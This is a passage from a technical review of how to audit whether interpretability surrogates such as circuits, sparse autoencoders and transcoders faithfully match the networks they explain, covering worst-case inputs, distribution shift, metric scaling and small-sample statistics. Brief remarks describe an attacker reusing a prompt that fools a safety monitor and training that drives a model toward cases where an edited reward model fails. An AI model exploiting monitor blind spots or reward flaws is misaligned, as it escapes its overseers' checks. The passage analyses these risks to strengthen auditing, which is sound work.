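The IOI result does not by itself show that averages hide failures, because the average was already poor enough to reveal a problem. When a network is almost certain of a name, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that name a probability below 3%.

The corrupted inputs also differed from those in the original research. There, the two sentences in an IOI pair had the same place and object, and only the names changed. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any clean sentence to go with any corrupted one. They also ran the test with the original pairing, on a million pairs drawn independently:

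| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The mean divergence on IOI fell by almost 90%, so most of the average divergence in the first test came from the freer pairing. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend that pairing by arguing that, in the published explanation of the circuit, neither the place nor the object helps to identify the name, so changing them should make no difference. The pairing is a fair test of the explanation, but it exaggerates how far the circuit departs from the network under the conditions researchers designed the circuit for.

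The restricted test gives a stronger reason to look at the tail. The IOI circuit's mean is now low, but its maximum is 15 times the mean, compared with about three times before. In the ten worst pairs, the circuit confidently repeats the giver's name. Eight of the ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, three of the eight possible objects, and in several a woman gives something to a man. The romantic pattern therefore remains after the change of pairing, but the worst pairs no longer follow the pattern of men giving to women. The "file" pattern also disappears, and the docstring circuit's worst mistakes now mostly consist of naming another parameter of the same function.

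Other forms of ablation change the result again. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the published IOI circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small. When they replaced the omitted heads' outputs with averages, the circuit agreed with the network on 99.5% of the sentences the network got right and 15.2% of those the network got wrong. With resample ablation, the figures were 91.2% and 40.6%. Auditors who report a circuit's worst inputs therefore also have to report which ablation they used.

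In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace sampling with proof. They join the network and the circuit into one model with a shared input and pass it to a verification program. The program tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a tolerance δ for every input within a set distance of some chosen examples. A second guarantee, for the ablation, requires the circuit to match the network on the chosen examples for all values the omitted components can take over a whole region of inputs.

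In experiments on standard image models from verification research, circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing with the network when the input changed slightly, whereas the new method produced circuits that were proven to keep agreeing. Such a proof is stronger than any percentile bound, but it covers only inputs near the chosen examples.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar structures

The best-controlled evidence on unfamiliar kinds of input comes from small models. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types. The models had to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after the opening one. Their second layer finds the matching opening bracket by comparing a query, a list of 32 numbers computed at the current position, with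 a key computed at each earlier position.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this step by keeping only the few directions along which keys and queries varied most on 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model matched almost 100% of the original's predictions on new strings whose bracket structure had occurred in training. On unseen structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often differed from it. The simplification seemed to preserve whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lose some information about the exact depth.

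This gap matters less for ordinary audits than it first appears. The strings with familiar structures were unusually easy, since none had more than 30 symbols. Friedman and colleagues also tested an ordinary held-out sample from the training distribution. Almost all of its strings had unseen structures, and the results closely matched those for long strings with unseen structures, so a random audit set would have exposed the problem.

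Strings nested more than ten deep are a real shift in the data, because the training data contained none. The original model was about 75% accurate on the deeper test set. A simplified model with eight directions failed at depths of 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded, so a reader relying on it would underestimate the network. Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, would lead a reader to overestimate the network. It matched the original on every test except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate.

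Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original model was consistently higher on Java. The largest gap came from a head that appears to copy words used earlier in the same function. Simplifying it to 16 of its 64 directions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Java code with deeper nesting produced no clear gap, perhaps because ordinary code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

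An audit on Java alone would have shown that the copying head was the worst one, but not how much worse the simplification becomes in other languages.

### Rules that agree on all familiar data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner example. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules classify every training string correctly. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires correct nesting.

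All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out data similar to their training data. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, the simplest being ")(". Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, and others rejected most of them. A third, smaller cluster accepted strings that began with an opening parenthesis, although they did not follow this rule on data similar to their training data.

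An auditor could use "accept if the counts are equal" as a readable surrogate for all 270 of these networks. Its fidelity to each would be at least 99% on the familiar data, but on the new strings it would be close to zero for any network that had fully learned the nesting rule. The two rules give the same answer on every string in the familiar data, so no group or slice of that data could distinguish them.

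Experiments that disable components can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues forced all attention heads to attend equally to every earlier position. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the new strings changed substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that looks dispensable on familiar data may determine the model's behavior on unfamiliar data, and a circuit based only on familiar data would omit it.

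Shifted data may not be the only way to detect the difference. Some heads tracked whether a string broke the nesting rule. Networks in which such heads appeared on familiar data were more likely to follow that rule on the new strings, even though one type of head worked against the rule when active. But Li and colleagues already knew which two rules to expect and could compare hundreds of networks.

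### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders outside their training data

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found a much larger failure in a model that answers questions about images. They trained SAEs on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, using 1.2 million captioned images. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the loss recovered was competitive with that of SAEs for text-only models.

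Rajaram and colleagues then inserted the SAEs while the model answered multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced the activations only at image positions. When they did so at every position, including the question text, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They think this probably happened because the training examples were mostly captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks contained more complex questions.

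That explanation is plausible but untested. The two evaluations differ in their measure as well as their data, and loss recovered can be high even when considerable loss remains, because it is measured relative to deleting a layer, which does so much damage. The SAEs also used only about five features at a time on average. Measuring KL divergence at all positions on both captions and questions would separate the effects of the data and the measure. Either way, the average that the researchers computed on captions did not predict what happened on the benchmarks.

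Other shifts do far less damage. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced part of GPT-2 small with transcoders and measured the change in average loss. The change was 0.028 on web text newer than the model, 0.020 on financial filings and 0.047 on prompts designed to induce false statements. Like other loss-based measures, this one may understate the disagreement.

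Lim and colleagues also explain why a shift in the data causes errors. An SAE or transcoder builds its output from a fixed set of directions learned on its training text. On other text, the activations may vary mainly along different directions, and the surrogate loses any part of them that its own directions can't represent. They prove that the avoidable part of this loss lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance between the two sets of directions.

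Their remedy rotates and refits the surrogate's directions, using about 2,000 activations from the new kind of text. On the prompts designed to induce false statements, it cut the loss change for GPT-2 small's transcoder from 0.047 to 0.001. For an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the loss change only from 0.065 to 0.060. The method needs no labels, but it needs a sample of the new text, so someone must first know about the shift.

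A shift in the data can also reverse the ranking of two surrogates. Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, replaced several layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with a module that needs less computation. They trained one version of the module to predict the next token and another to reproduce the output of the replaced layers. The first had a lower loss on familiar text, by 0.19 nats (0.27 bits) per token, but the second had a lower loss in all nine comparisons on shifted text. The modules were designed to save computation, not to be readable, and the study compared them on prediction loss instead of fidelity. Still, a developer who chose between them using only familiar text would have picked the one that did worse on shifted text.

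*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a smaller reversal for SAEs. On web text, GPT-2's predictions were 1–3% closer to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, with a new type of SAE inserted than with a standard one. On 2,048 IOI prompts, GPT-2 was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new type.

### When a worst input is too rare or too odd to matter

Critics of worst-case testing reply that any surrogate simpler than its network will fail somewhere, so an auditor who searches long enough will always find a terrible input, and that input may have no practical importance. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that a result on a single input is weak evidence of whether a circuit and a network compute alike. Adding components to a circuit can bring it closer to the network overall while moving it further away on one input.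 A single worst input is therefore a poor basis for ranking circuits.

Rare errors matter little when people use the surrogate a limited number of times, each mistake does little harm, and inputs arrive by chance from the population the auditor sampled. If a tree misrepresents its network on one patient in 100,000 and a clinic consults the tree 500 times a year, the clinic can expect one such case in 200 years. At the same rate, a surrogate that monitors a billion queries a day would misrepresent its network 10,000 times a day.

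*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate such risks from small tests. For each query, the researchers measured the probability p that a language model would produce a harmful output, and converted it to the score −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Their forecasts from 900 queries of the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of misuse tests.

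*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and checks them on the rest. An auditor might extrapolate the upper tail of a surrogate's KL divergences in the same way, but would need to test the extrapolation on held-out inputs. Both methods assume that future queries resemble the sampled ones.

Rare errors matter when someone can select the inputs. An attacker who finds one prompt on which a safety monitor misreads the network can send it repeatedly, however rare such prompts are in the audit set. Training can have the same effect without an attacker. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso imagine developers who edit a reward model, which scores another model's behavior during training, so that its scores better reflect human values. Training may then push the other model toward the unusual cases where the edit fails,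 because those cases earn high scores.

Rare inputs can also be the ones people most want to understand. GPT-2 small made only 884 mistakes on 100,000 IOI sentences. Zhang and colleagues' measurements with average replacement values imply that the published circuit would match the network on about 98.8% of all sentences but reproduce only 15.2% of its mistakes. Someone using the circuit to study those mistakes would usually find that it gave the right answer where the network had erred. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 omitted components, each an attention head at a particular position, and raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other sentences fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but the circuit became considerably larger.

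The objection that the worst inputs are odd is stronger when the disagreement would not change what a reader concludes. On the greater-than circuit's worst pairs, for example, the circuit's first choice still matched the network's. Near-ties are another example, because a small difference can reverse the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the network's mistakes with correct answers where the choice was equally close. For one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, tested on science questions, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers, 54.9% on mistakes and 46.7% on the close correct answers. The circuit seemed weak on mistakes because it was weak on close decisions. In the IOI tests, however, mistakes remained harder to reproduce even after this correction.

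An unfamiliar input may also be too odd to be worth testing because nobody would use the network on it. Random characters might expose a huge divergence between the surrogate and the network without affecting any decision. A new language or a more complicated question is worth testing if the developer expects users to bring it. The choice of shift therefore matters as much as the decision to test one, as the simplification that failed only on deeply nested brackets shows. An auditor also has to allow for ordinary variation between samples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on new variants of their tasks and found that resampling the test data alone could change a circuit's faithfulness score by a median of 5.6 points.

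## Whether fidelity can be compared across groups

Suppose a surrogate agrees with its network on 97% of English text and 90% of Polish text. The surrogate may represent the network less well on Polish, but the gap may also arise because fewer predictions are easy in Polish, or because the score divides by a quantity that differs between the languages. Similar problems arise when comparing an ordinary classifier's scores across groups, but an auditor resolves them differently when predictions are compared with a network's outputs instead of true labels.

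### A network as the reference

Human labels contain mistakes, and the error rate may differ between groups. If annotators mislabel 2% of English examples and 10% of Polish ones, a perfect classifier appears to do eight points worse on Polish. An audit of a surrogate avoids this problem because the network's output is the right answer by definition. The auditor can also label any number of inputs by running the network on them.

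An auditor is limited by how many members of the group they can find. If a dataset contains 60 law students of one race, running the network more often doesn't add any students. The auditor could create artificial records by altering real ones, but these might not resemble the records of real group members. Text is easier to find, as Muhamed and colleagues showed by searching for physics text.

The change of reference also changes which groups look bad. In the housing experiment in *Faithful to What?*, the network learned from districts in the middle 80% of the income range and then made predictions for the poorest and richest tenths. Its typical error barely rose in the poorest districts, where the linear surrogate's fidelity collapsed. In the richest districts its error rose by almost 80%, yet fidelity stayed the same:

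| | Surrogate closer to the network | Surrogate further from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network more accurate | Middle-income districts (error 0.52, fidelity 0.65) | Poorest districts (error 0.55, fidelity 0.29) |
| Network less accurate | Richest districts (error 0.93, fidelity 0.65) | Sentences on which GPT-2 small names the wrong person |

*The last cell refers to the published IOI circuit, which seldom reproduced these mistakes when average values replaced the omitted heads.*

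A search for the network's errors would find the richest districts and miss the poorest. Lists of groups where a network is known to make mistakes are therefore an unreliable guide to where its surrogate fails.

The accuracy of the network and the surrogate doesn't determine the surrogate's fidelity either. With yes-or-no predictions, the two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the network is wrong on a fraction a of a group and the surrogate on a fraction b, both below one half, they can disagree on anywhere from |a − b| to a + b of the group. For example, if both models are 90% accurate in each of two groups, they may agree on everyone in the first group and disagree on 20% of the second.

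### Loss recovered and other scaled scores

Loss recovered is the usual score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs):

loss recovered = (loss with the layer deleted − loss with the layer reconstructed) / (loss with the layer deleted − original loss).

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than deletion scores 0%. The denominator is the damage that deletion does, which can differ between groups. In this example, the reconstruction costs both groups 0.3 nats per token:

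| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss with the layer deleted | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Loss with the layer reconstructed | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Increase due to reconstruction | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss recovered | 96.7% | 90.0% |

In both groups, an increase of 0.3 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the actual next token falls by about 26%. Group B appears to lose three times as much only because deleting the layer raises the loss a third as much there as in the other group.

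Equal scores can also hide a difference in how much reconstruction harms the predictions. If reconstruction raised the loss by 0.9 nats in group A, both groups would score 90%, although the probability of the actual token would fall by 59% in group A and 26% in group B. The choice of what replaces the deleted activations can also determine whether the scores differ. Suppose that using their mean instead of zeros gave a loss of 6.0 in group A and left group B's figures unchanged. With the original increase of 0.3 nats, both groups would again score 90%.

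*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports the increase in loss without normalizing it. This raw increase is a better starting point for comparing groups than loss recovered, which measures how much of the layer's contribution the reconstruction preserves.

The fidelity score in the housing experiment has a denominator too. It is

1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's output).

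A mean squared difference of 0.07 gives a score of 0.65 if the variance is 0.2 and 0.30 if the variance is 0.1. The score could fall from 0.65 to 0.289 without any increase in the mean squared difference if the variance of the network's predictions were about half as large among the poorest districts. Publishing the mean squared difference and the variance separately would show how much each contributed to the fall.

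### Easy predictions, baselines and ceilings

Agreement can be high even when a surrogate has learned nothing, because many tokens are easy to predict. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, measured this directly. They wanted to explain how fine-tuning had turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, into a model that reasons at length, the target. Their adapters are small transcoders that run beside the base model's MLPs and supply the change that fine-tuning made. Hu and colleagues compared several models' most likely next tokens with the target's at 5 million positions:

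| Model | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8% |
| Target with the base model's MLPs | 71.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapters | 86.4% |
| The same, with the densest adapters | 90.8% |
| The same, with freely fine-tuned MLPs | 91.5% |

Without any adapters, the base model agreed with the target at about 61% of positions. A fairer baseline is the model with everything except the adapters, which agreed at 71.5%. The last row gives a ceiling, which is what MLPs can achieve when they don't have to be readable. Hu and colleagues expected even this model to fall short, because the target had learned from 800,000 examples written by one model, while their own training set contained 50,000 written by another. The densest adapters gained 19.3 of the 20 percentage points between the baseline and the ceiling.

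Both limits can differ between groups, so one pair of figures for the whole audit set is not enough. Consider a surrogate tested on two kinds of text:

| | Program code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 50% |
| Surrogate | 92% | 80% |
| Ceiling | 98% | 85% |
| Share of the possible gain | 67% | 86% |

A reader should trust the surrogate less on conversation, where it disagrees with the network more often, but a developer has more room to improve it on code. The share of the possible gain is calculated by dividing by the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. With a baseline of 96% and a ceiling of 98%, an error of one percentage point in the surrogate's score moves the share by 50 points.

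For a decision tree, the simplest baseline always predicts the network's most common output in the group. The fidelity of a large, unreadable model trained on the same data can estimate the highest achievable fidelity.

Fidelity scores may also differ between groups only because one group contains more easy inputs. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its network on 99% of tokens where the network is confident and on 70% of the others, in every language. If the network is confident on 80% of English tokens and 50% of Polish ones, agreement is 93.2% in English and 84.5% in Polish. The surrogate will mislead Polish readers more often, but it handles comparable tokens equally well, so recalculating both scores with the same mix of confident and uncertain tokens removes the gap.

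An auditor can always make this correction because the network's confidence is known for every input. *Circuit Tracing* excluded easy tokens by testing its 18-layer replacement model only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models' first choices matched on 50% of these tokens. Even if the surrogates were the same, that figure couldn't be compared with the 90.8% that Hu and colleagues found on unfiltered text.

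### Matching a layer and matching the whole network

Researchers can compare a transcoder's output with the output of the layer it replaces, or compare the whole network's predictions before and after the replacement. The results may conflict because later layers use some parts of a layer's output more than others. Suppose a layer outputs the numbers (10, 1), and later layers use only the second. A transcoder that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1 but loses the number that later layers use. One that outputs (7, 1) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the network's prediction unchanged.

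Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that two measures of fidelity disagreed about which surrogate was better in real models. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through a trained linear correction. On Gemma 3 4B, this kept the whole network's predictions closer to the original's, measured by KL divergence, than transcoders did. But the transcoders reproduced each layer's output much better, leaving less of its variance unexplained. Further corrections brought the pruned MLPs' outputs closer to the original layers' outputs without improving the network's predictions.

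The comparison favors the pruned neurons somewhat, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence. The comparison still shows that the two measures can rank surrogates in opposite orders. Hu and colleagues found a related conflict when they removed a training term that tests each model's activations in the other model's remaining layers. The activations still matched closely, but replacing only some of the layers changed the predictions much more.

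Layer scores are also hard to compare between groups because they divide the error by how much the layer's output varies within each group. A low layer score for Polish may reflect uniform activations or errors that don't affect later layers. The divergence between the two networks' predictions is closer to what a reader wants to know.

Whole-network scores depend on how much of the network the auditor replaces. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model stayed close to its usual performance when transcoders replaced the MLPs in its late layers, but did worse when they replaced the MLPs in all layers and at all positions. An auditor should therefore replace the same layers and kinds of position for every group.

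### Error terms guarantee a perfect match

To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model, which Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, describe as three substitutions in an image generator. They hold the attention patterns at the values they take on that prompt, do the same for the denominators used to normalize activations, and replace each MLP with a transcoder plus an error term. The error term is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output on the same prompt:

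transcoder output + (MLP output − transcoder output) = MLP output.

The equation holds for any transcoder. If the MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 4, the error term is 1. If the transcoder outputs 0 for every input, the error term for this input is 5, and the sum is still 5. Agreement is therefore 100% in every group, so worst-group fidelity is also 100%, even if the transcoder ignores one language.

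An auditor can still compare the size of the error terms across groups. If they make up 10% of the MLP's output on English and 60% on Polish, the readable part accounts for much less of the computation on Polish. A more direct test is to remove the error terms and measure agreement again, as *Circuit Tracing* does for its 50% figure.

The distinction matters when researchers use fidelity to rule out an alternative explanation. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how language models of four sizes extract, store and retrieve facts about a user. They found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model. To check that a poor surrogate was not the reason, they compared each surrogate with its original model on 150 prompts. The top predictions matched on 97.3–98.7% of prompts, and the average KL divergence was below 0.003.

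The description of this check doesn't specify whether the replacement models included error terms, although the models used to trace circuits did. Without error terms, the result is good evidence that the transcoders work about equally well at all four sizes on these prompts. But if error terms were included, the small remaining differences could be rounding errors, and the check would not be evidence of how well the transcoders work.

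### Matching predictions without matching reasons

A surrogate may predict the network's answer correctly and still respond to different parts of the input than the network does. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They asked whether researchers can use an open model, whose internals they can inspect, to explain a closed one. The method carries over directly to transcoders and trees, but the results do not, because the open models were not trained to imitate the closed ones.

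Chlenski and colleagues gave 11 models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds, which they call the sentence's attribution. For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a linear fit to the other's.

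The models' attributions were related but far from interchangeable. With sentence deletion, the median r² between models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Shuffling the sentence attributions gave 0.175, and measuring the same models repeatedly put the ceiling at 0.913 or higher. With single-word deletion, the median was 0.719 for predictions and 0.168 for attributions.

The high score for predictions is less impressive than it looks. Two models that both tend to answer correctly will have high log-odds on one set of questions and low log-odds on the other, which produces a strong correlation even if they share nothing else. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by true answer, the gap almost disappeared:

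| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "no", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

*Median r² over pairs of models, for deleted sentences.*

The last two rows reverse the original result, but selecting questions that both models answer correctly also narrows the range of their log-odds, which tends to lower r². Chlenski and colleagues present these rows only as a diagnostic. The attributions change much less with the choice of questions, because measuring the change in log-odds after a deletion removes the difference between "yes" and "no" questions.

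A difference in the mix of answers can create a gap in r² between groups. Suppose two models' log-odds are each +2 on "yes" questions and −2 on "no" questions, plus noise with a variance of 1 that is independent for each model. In a group with equal numbers of both answers, r² is 0.64. In a group where 90% of the answers are "yes", it is 0.35. The relationship between the models is the same in both groups, and r² is zero among the "yes" questions alone and among the "no" questions alone. An auditor who uses correlations should calculate them separately for each answer.

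Attribution scores also vary between kinds of input. Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o on 82% of the questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, and on 47% of the rest. On the first set, chance would give 29%, and a baseline that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question would give 63%. That baseline may also do worse on the other questions, so we can't tell from the 35-point difference alone how much more Qwen contributes on the first set.

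Surrogates trained to imitate a network can also match its outputs while computing them differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input. About 5% of the training data was a single repeated point, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this point and produced all three nonzero outputs at once. Its output there was correct, but slightly lowering the first input would change all three outputs instead of only the first.

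Olah calls these results preliminary. If they hold for language models, a surrogate could match the network's outputs very closely on heavily repeated text, such as license notices, while using the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another case, in which transcoders that span several layers replace a computation of many steps with several shorter ones. Penalties for using many features encourage this.

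Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how an MLP and its transcoder in a real model respond to small changes in their input. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two patterns of response was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Olah argues that a perfect match is not desirable, since part of an MLP's response comes from unrelated features that share neurons. Even so, a similarity of 0.3 is low enough that the transcoder could be using a different mechanism from the MLP.

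This matters most when someone draws conclusions from what a surrogate lacks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that finding no circuit for deception in a surrogate does not show that the original model has none. This remains true even if the surrogate's outputs closely match the original model's in every group.

### Choosing what to report

The most useful headline score for a group is one without a group-specific denominator: the disagreement rate for a classifier, or the mean KL divergence for a language model, with error terms left out. Beside it, the auditor should publish:

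- the number of inputs in the group and how the auditor found them;
- the network's own accuracy or loss, so that readers can tell errors from disagreements;
- a baseline and a ceiling, measured on the same inputs as the surrogate;
- agreement at matched levels of the network's confidence;
- for yes-or-no predictions, the mean signed residual, which determines how far the surrogate distorts comparisons between groups.

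A developer who prefers percentages can divide every group's increase in loss by the same number, such as the average increase from deleting the layer. In the earlier example, deleting the layer raises the loss by 9 nats in group A and 3 in group B. If the groups are equally large, the average is 6, and both groups score 95%. Publishing each group's loss with the original layer, with the layer deleted and with the layer reconstructed would let readers calculate either version.

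Chlenski and colleagues recommend reporting attribution fidelity alongside prediction fidelity whenever someone uses one model to explain another, and choosing an intervention that fits the claim. Deleting words is suitable for testing a claim about which words influenced an answer, but testing a claim about a circuit requires changing the components inside the network and checking that the surrogate responds in the same way. The auditor should choose the test and the score before seeing the results, because an auditor who chooses afterwards could often find a metric on which the gap disappears.

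## Whether the worst score is more than noise

The lowest of several scores tends to make a surrogate look worse than it is, because the lowest score is often low partly by chance. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its network on exactly 95% of inputs in each of 20 groups, and an auditor tests 50 inputs from each group. The surrogate will disagree with the network on an average of 2.5 tested inputs per group, but on six in some groups and none in others. The lowest of the 20 observed scores averages about 89% and the highest nearly 100%. The auditor would typically report a gap of 11 points between groups that have the same fidelity.

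The lowest score drops further as the auditor adds groups, and stays closer to the truth if the groups are larger:

| Number of groups | 50 inputs per group | 500 inputs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 85.9% | 92.4% |

*Average of the lowest observed score when true fidelity is 95% in every group.*

Worst-group scores from two audits are comparable only if the audits used similar numbers of groups of similar sizes. When group sizes differ within one audit, the highest and lowest scores both tend to come from small groups.

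An auditor can find a baseline for the worst score by keeping the groups fixed and reassigning the disagreements to inputs at random. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how low the worst score would fall if disagreements had nothing to do with the groups. In the example with 20 groups of 50, the worst score would be 88% or lower about half the time, so an observed score of 88% would be no evidence of a gap.

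### Why measures of disparity come out too high

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same problem in six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups. These measures include the difference between the best and worst group, the largest deviation from the average, and the variance. In a simulation with 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A model's performance could therefore seem to vary more by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age bands.

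The bias has the same cause as the flaw in Balagopalan and colleagues' significance test. Chance can create a gap between equal groups, and because the gap is never negative, these chance gaps can't cancel out.

For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive its exact size:

expected variance of the observed scores = true variance + average of σₖ²,

where σₖ is the standard error of group k's score. In the example above, the true variance is zero and each σₖ² is 0.95 × 0.05/50 = 0.00095. The observed scores will therefore have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points without any real difference. Lum and colleagues correct for this by estimating each σₖ² from the data and subtracting the average. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

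The correction gives a good single estimate, but putting an interval around it is harder. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the auditor resamples each group's data with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

This fails here because the bootstrap adds a second layer of noise. The observed score already differs from the true score by chance, and each new sample differs from the observed score by chance again. For a group of n people with a true score of μ, the variance of a resampled score is

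2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

almost twice the original μ(1 − μ)/n. Subtracting the noise once leaves about half of it in place, so the whole interval sits too high. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" version subtracts the full amount from every resampled variance. They tested all three versions on 100 groups:

| True scores | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
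| All 80% | All 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 10% to 90% | All 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

*Share of 1,000 simulations in which a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.*

The correction changed the conclusion on the Adult income data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier and tested it on about 14,650 people. The smallest of the eight age groups had about 15 members, and the smallest of the five racial groups had about 130. They examined the true positive rate, the share of high earners the classifier identifies. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of this rate across groups excluded zero for both race and age, which would suggest a definite disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The rates may differ between groups, but these data can't rule out that they are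 equal.

A corrected variance helps determine whether fidelity varies between groups at all, but identifying the group where the surrogate has poor fidelity requires testing each group.

### How many inputs a group needs

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a surrogate disagrees with its network on less than 1% of a group. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs would be at most 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 inputs without a disagreement are enough at 95% confidence.

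An auditor who tests 100 groups this way has 100 chances to draw a false conclusion. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of groups, which keeps the chance of any false conclusion below 5%. Each group then needs 757 inputs without a disagreement.

| Groups tested | Inputs per group to show disagreement below 1% | Inputs per group to detect fidelity of 90% |
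|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | about 150 |
| 20 | 597 | about 300 |
| 100 | 757 | about 375 |

*The middle column assumes that no disagreement occurs. The last column gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting that a group's fidelity is 90% when the auditor requires 95%.*

Testing 100 groups instead of one takes only about two and a half times as many inputs per group. Finding enough inputs from rare groups is the greater difficulty.

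The requirement of no disagreements is also strict. A surrogate with a true disagreement rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard, but it would have no disagreements on 299 inputs only 22% of the time. The auditor can allow one disagreement by testing 473 inputs, or two by testing 628. The auditor has to choose one of these plans in advance, because adding inputs until the surrogate passes would approve too many surrogates that don't meet the standard.

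Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for groups this small. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language model tests, advises against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a surrogate agrees with its network on all 50 inputs in a group, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width around 100%. An exact calculation still allows a disagreement rate as high as 5.8%.

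### Certifying groups and flagging them

Bonferroni's correction treats every group as a separate test, which wastes data when groups overlap, as "women" and "women under 25" do. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents methods that account for the overlap. It distinguishes certifying a group, which means showing that the model does well enough on it, from flagging a group, which means reporting that the model does too badly on it.

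For certification, they calculate limits that hold for all groups at once, called simultaneous bounds. Applied to a surrogate, the procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the disagreement rate in each group.
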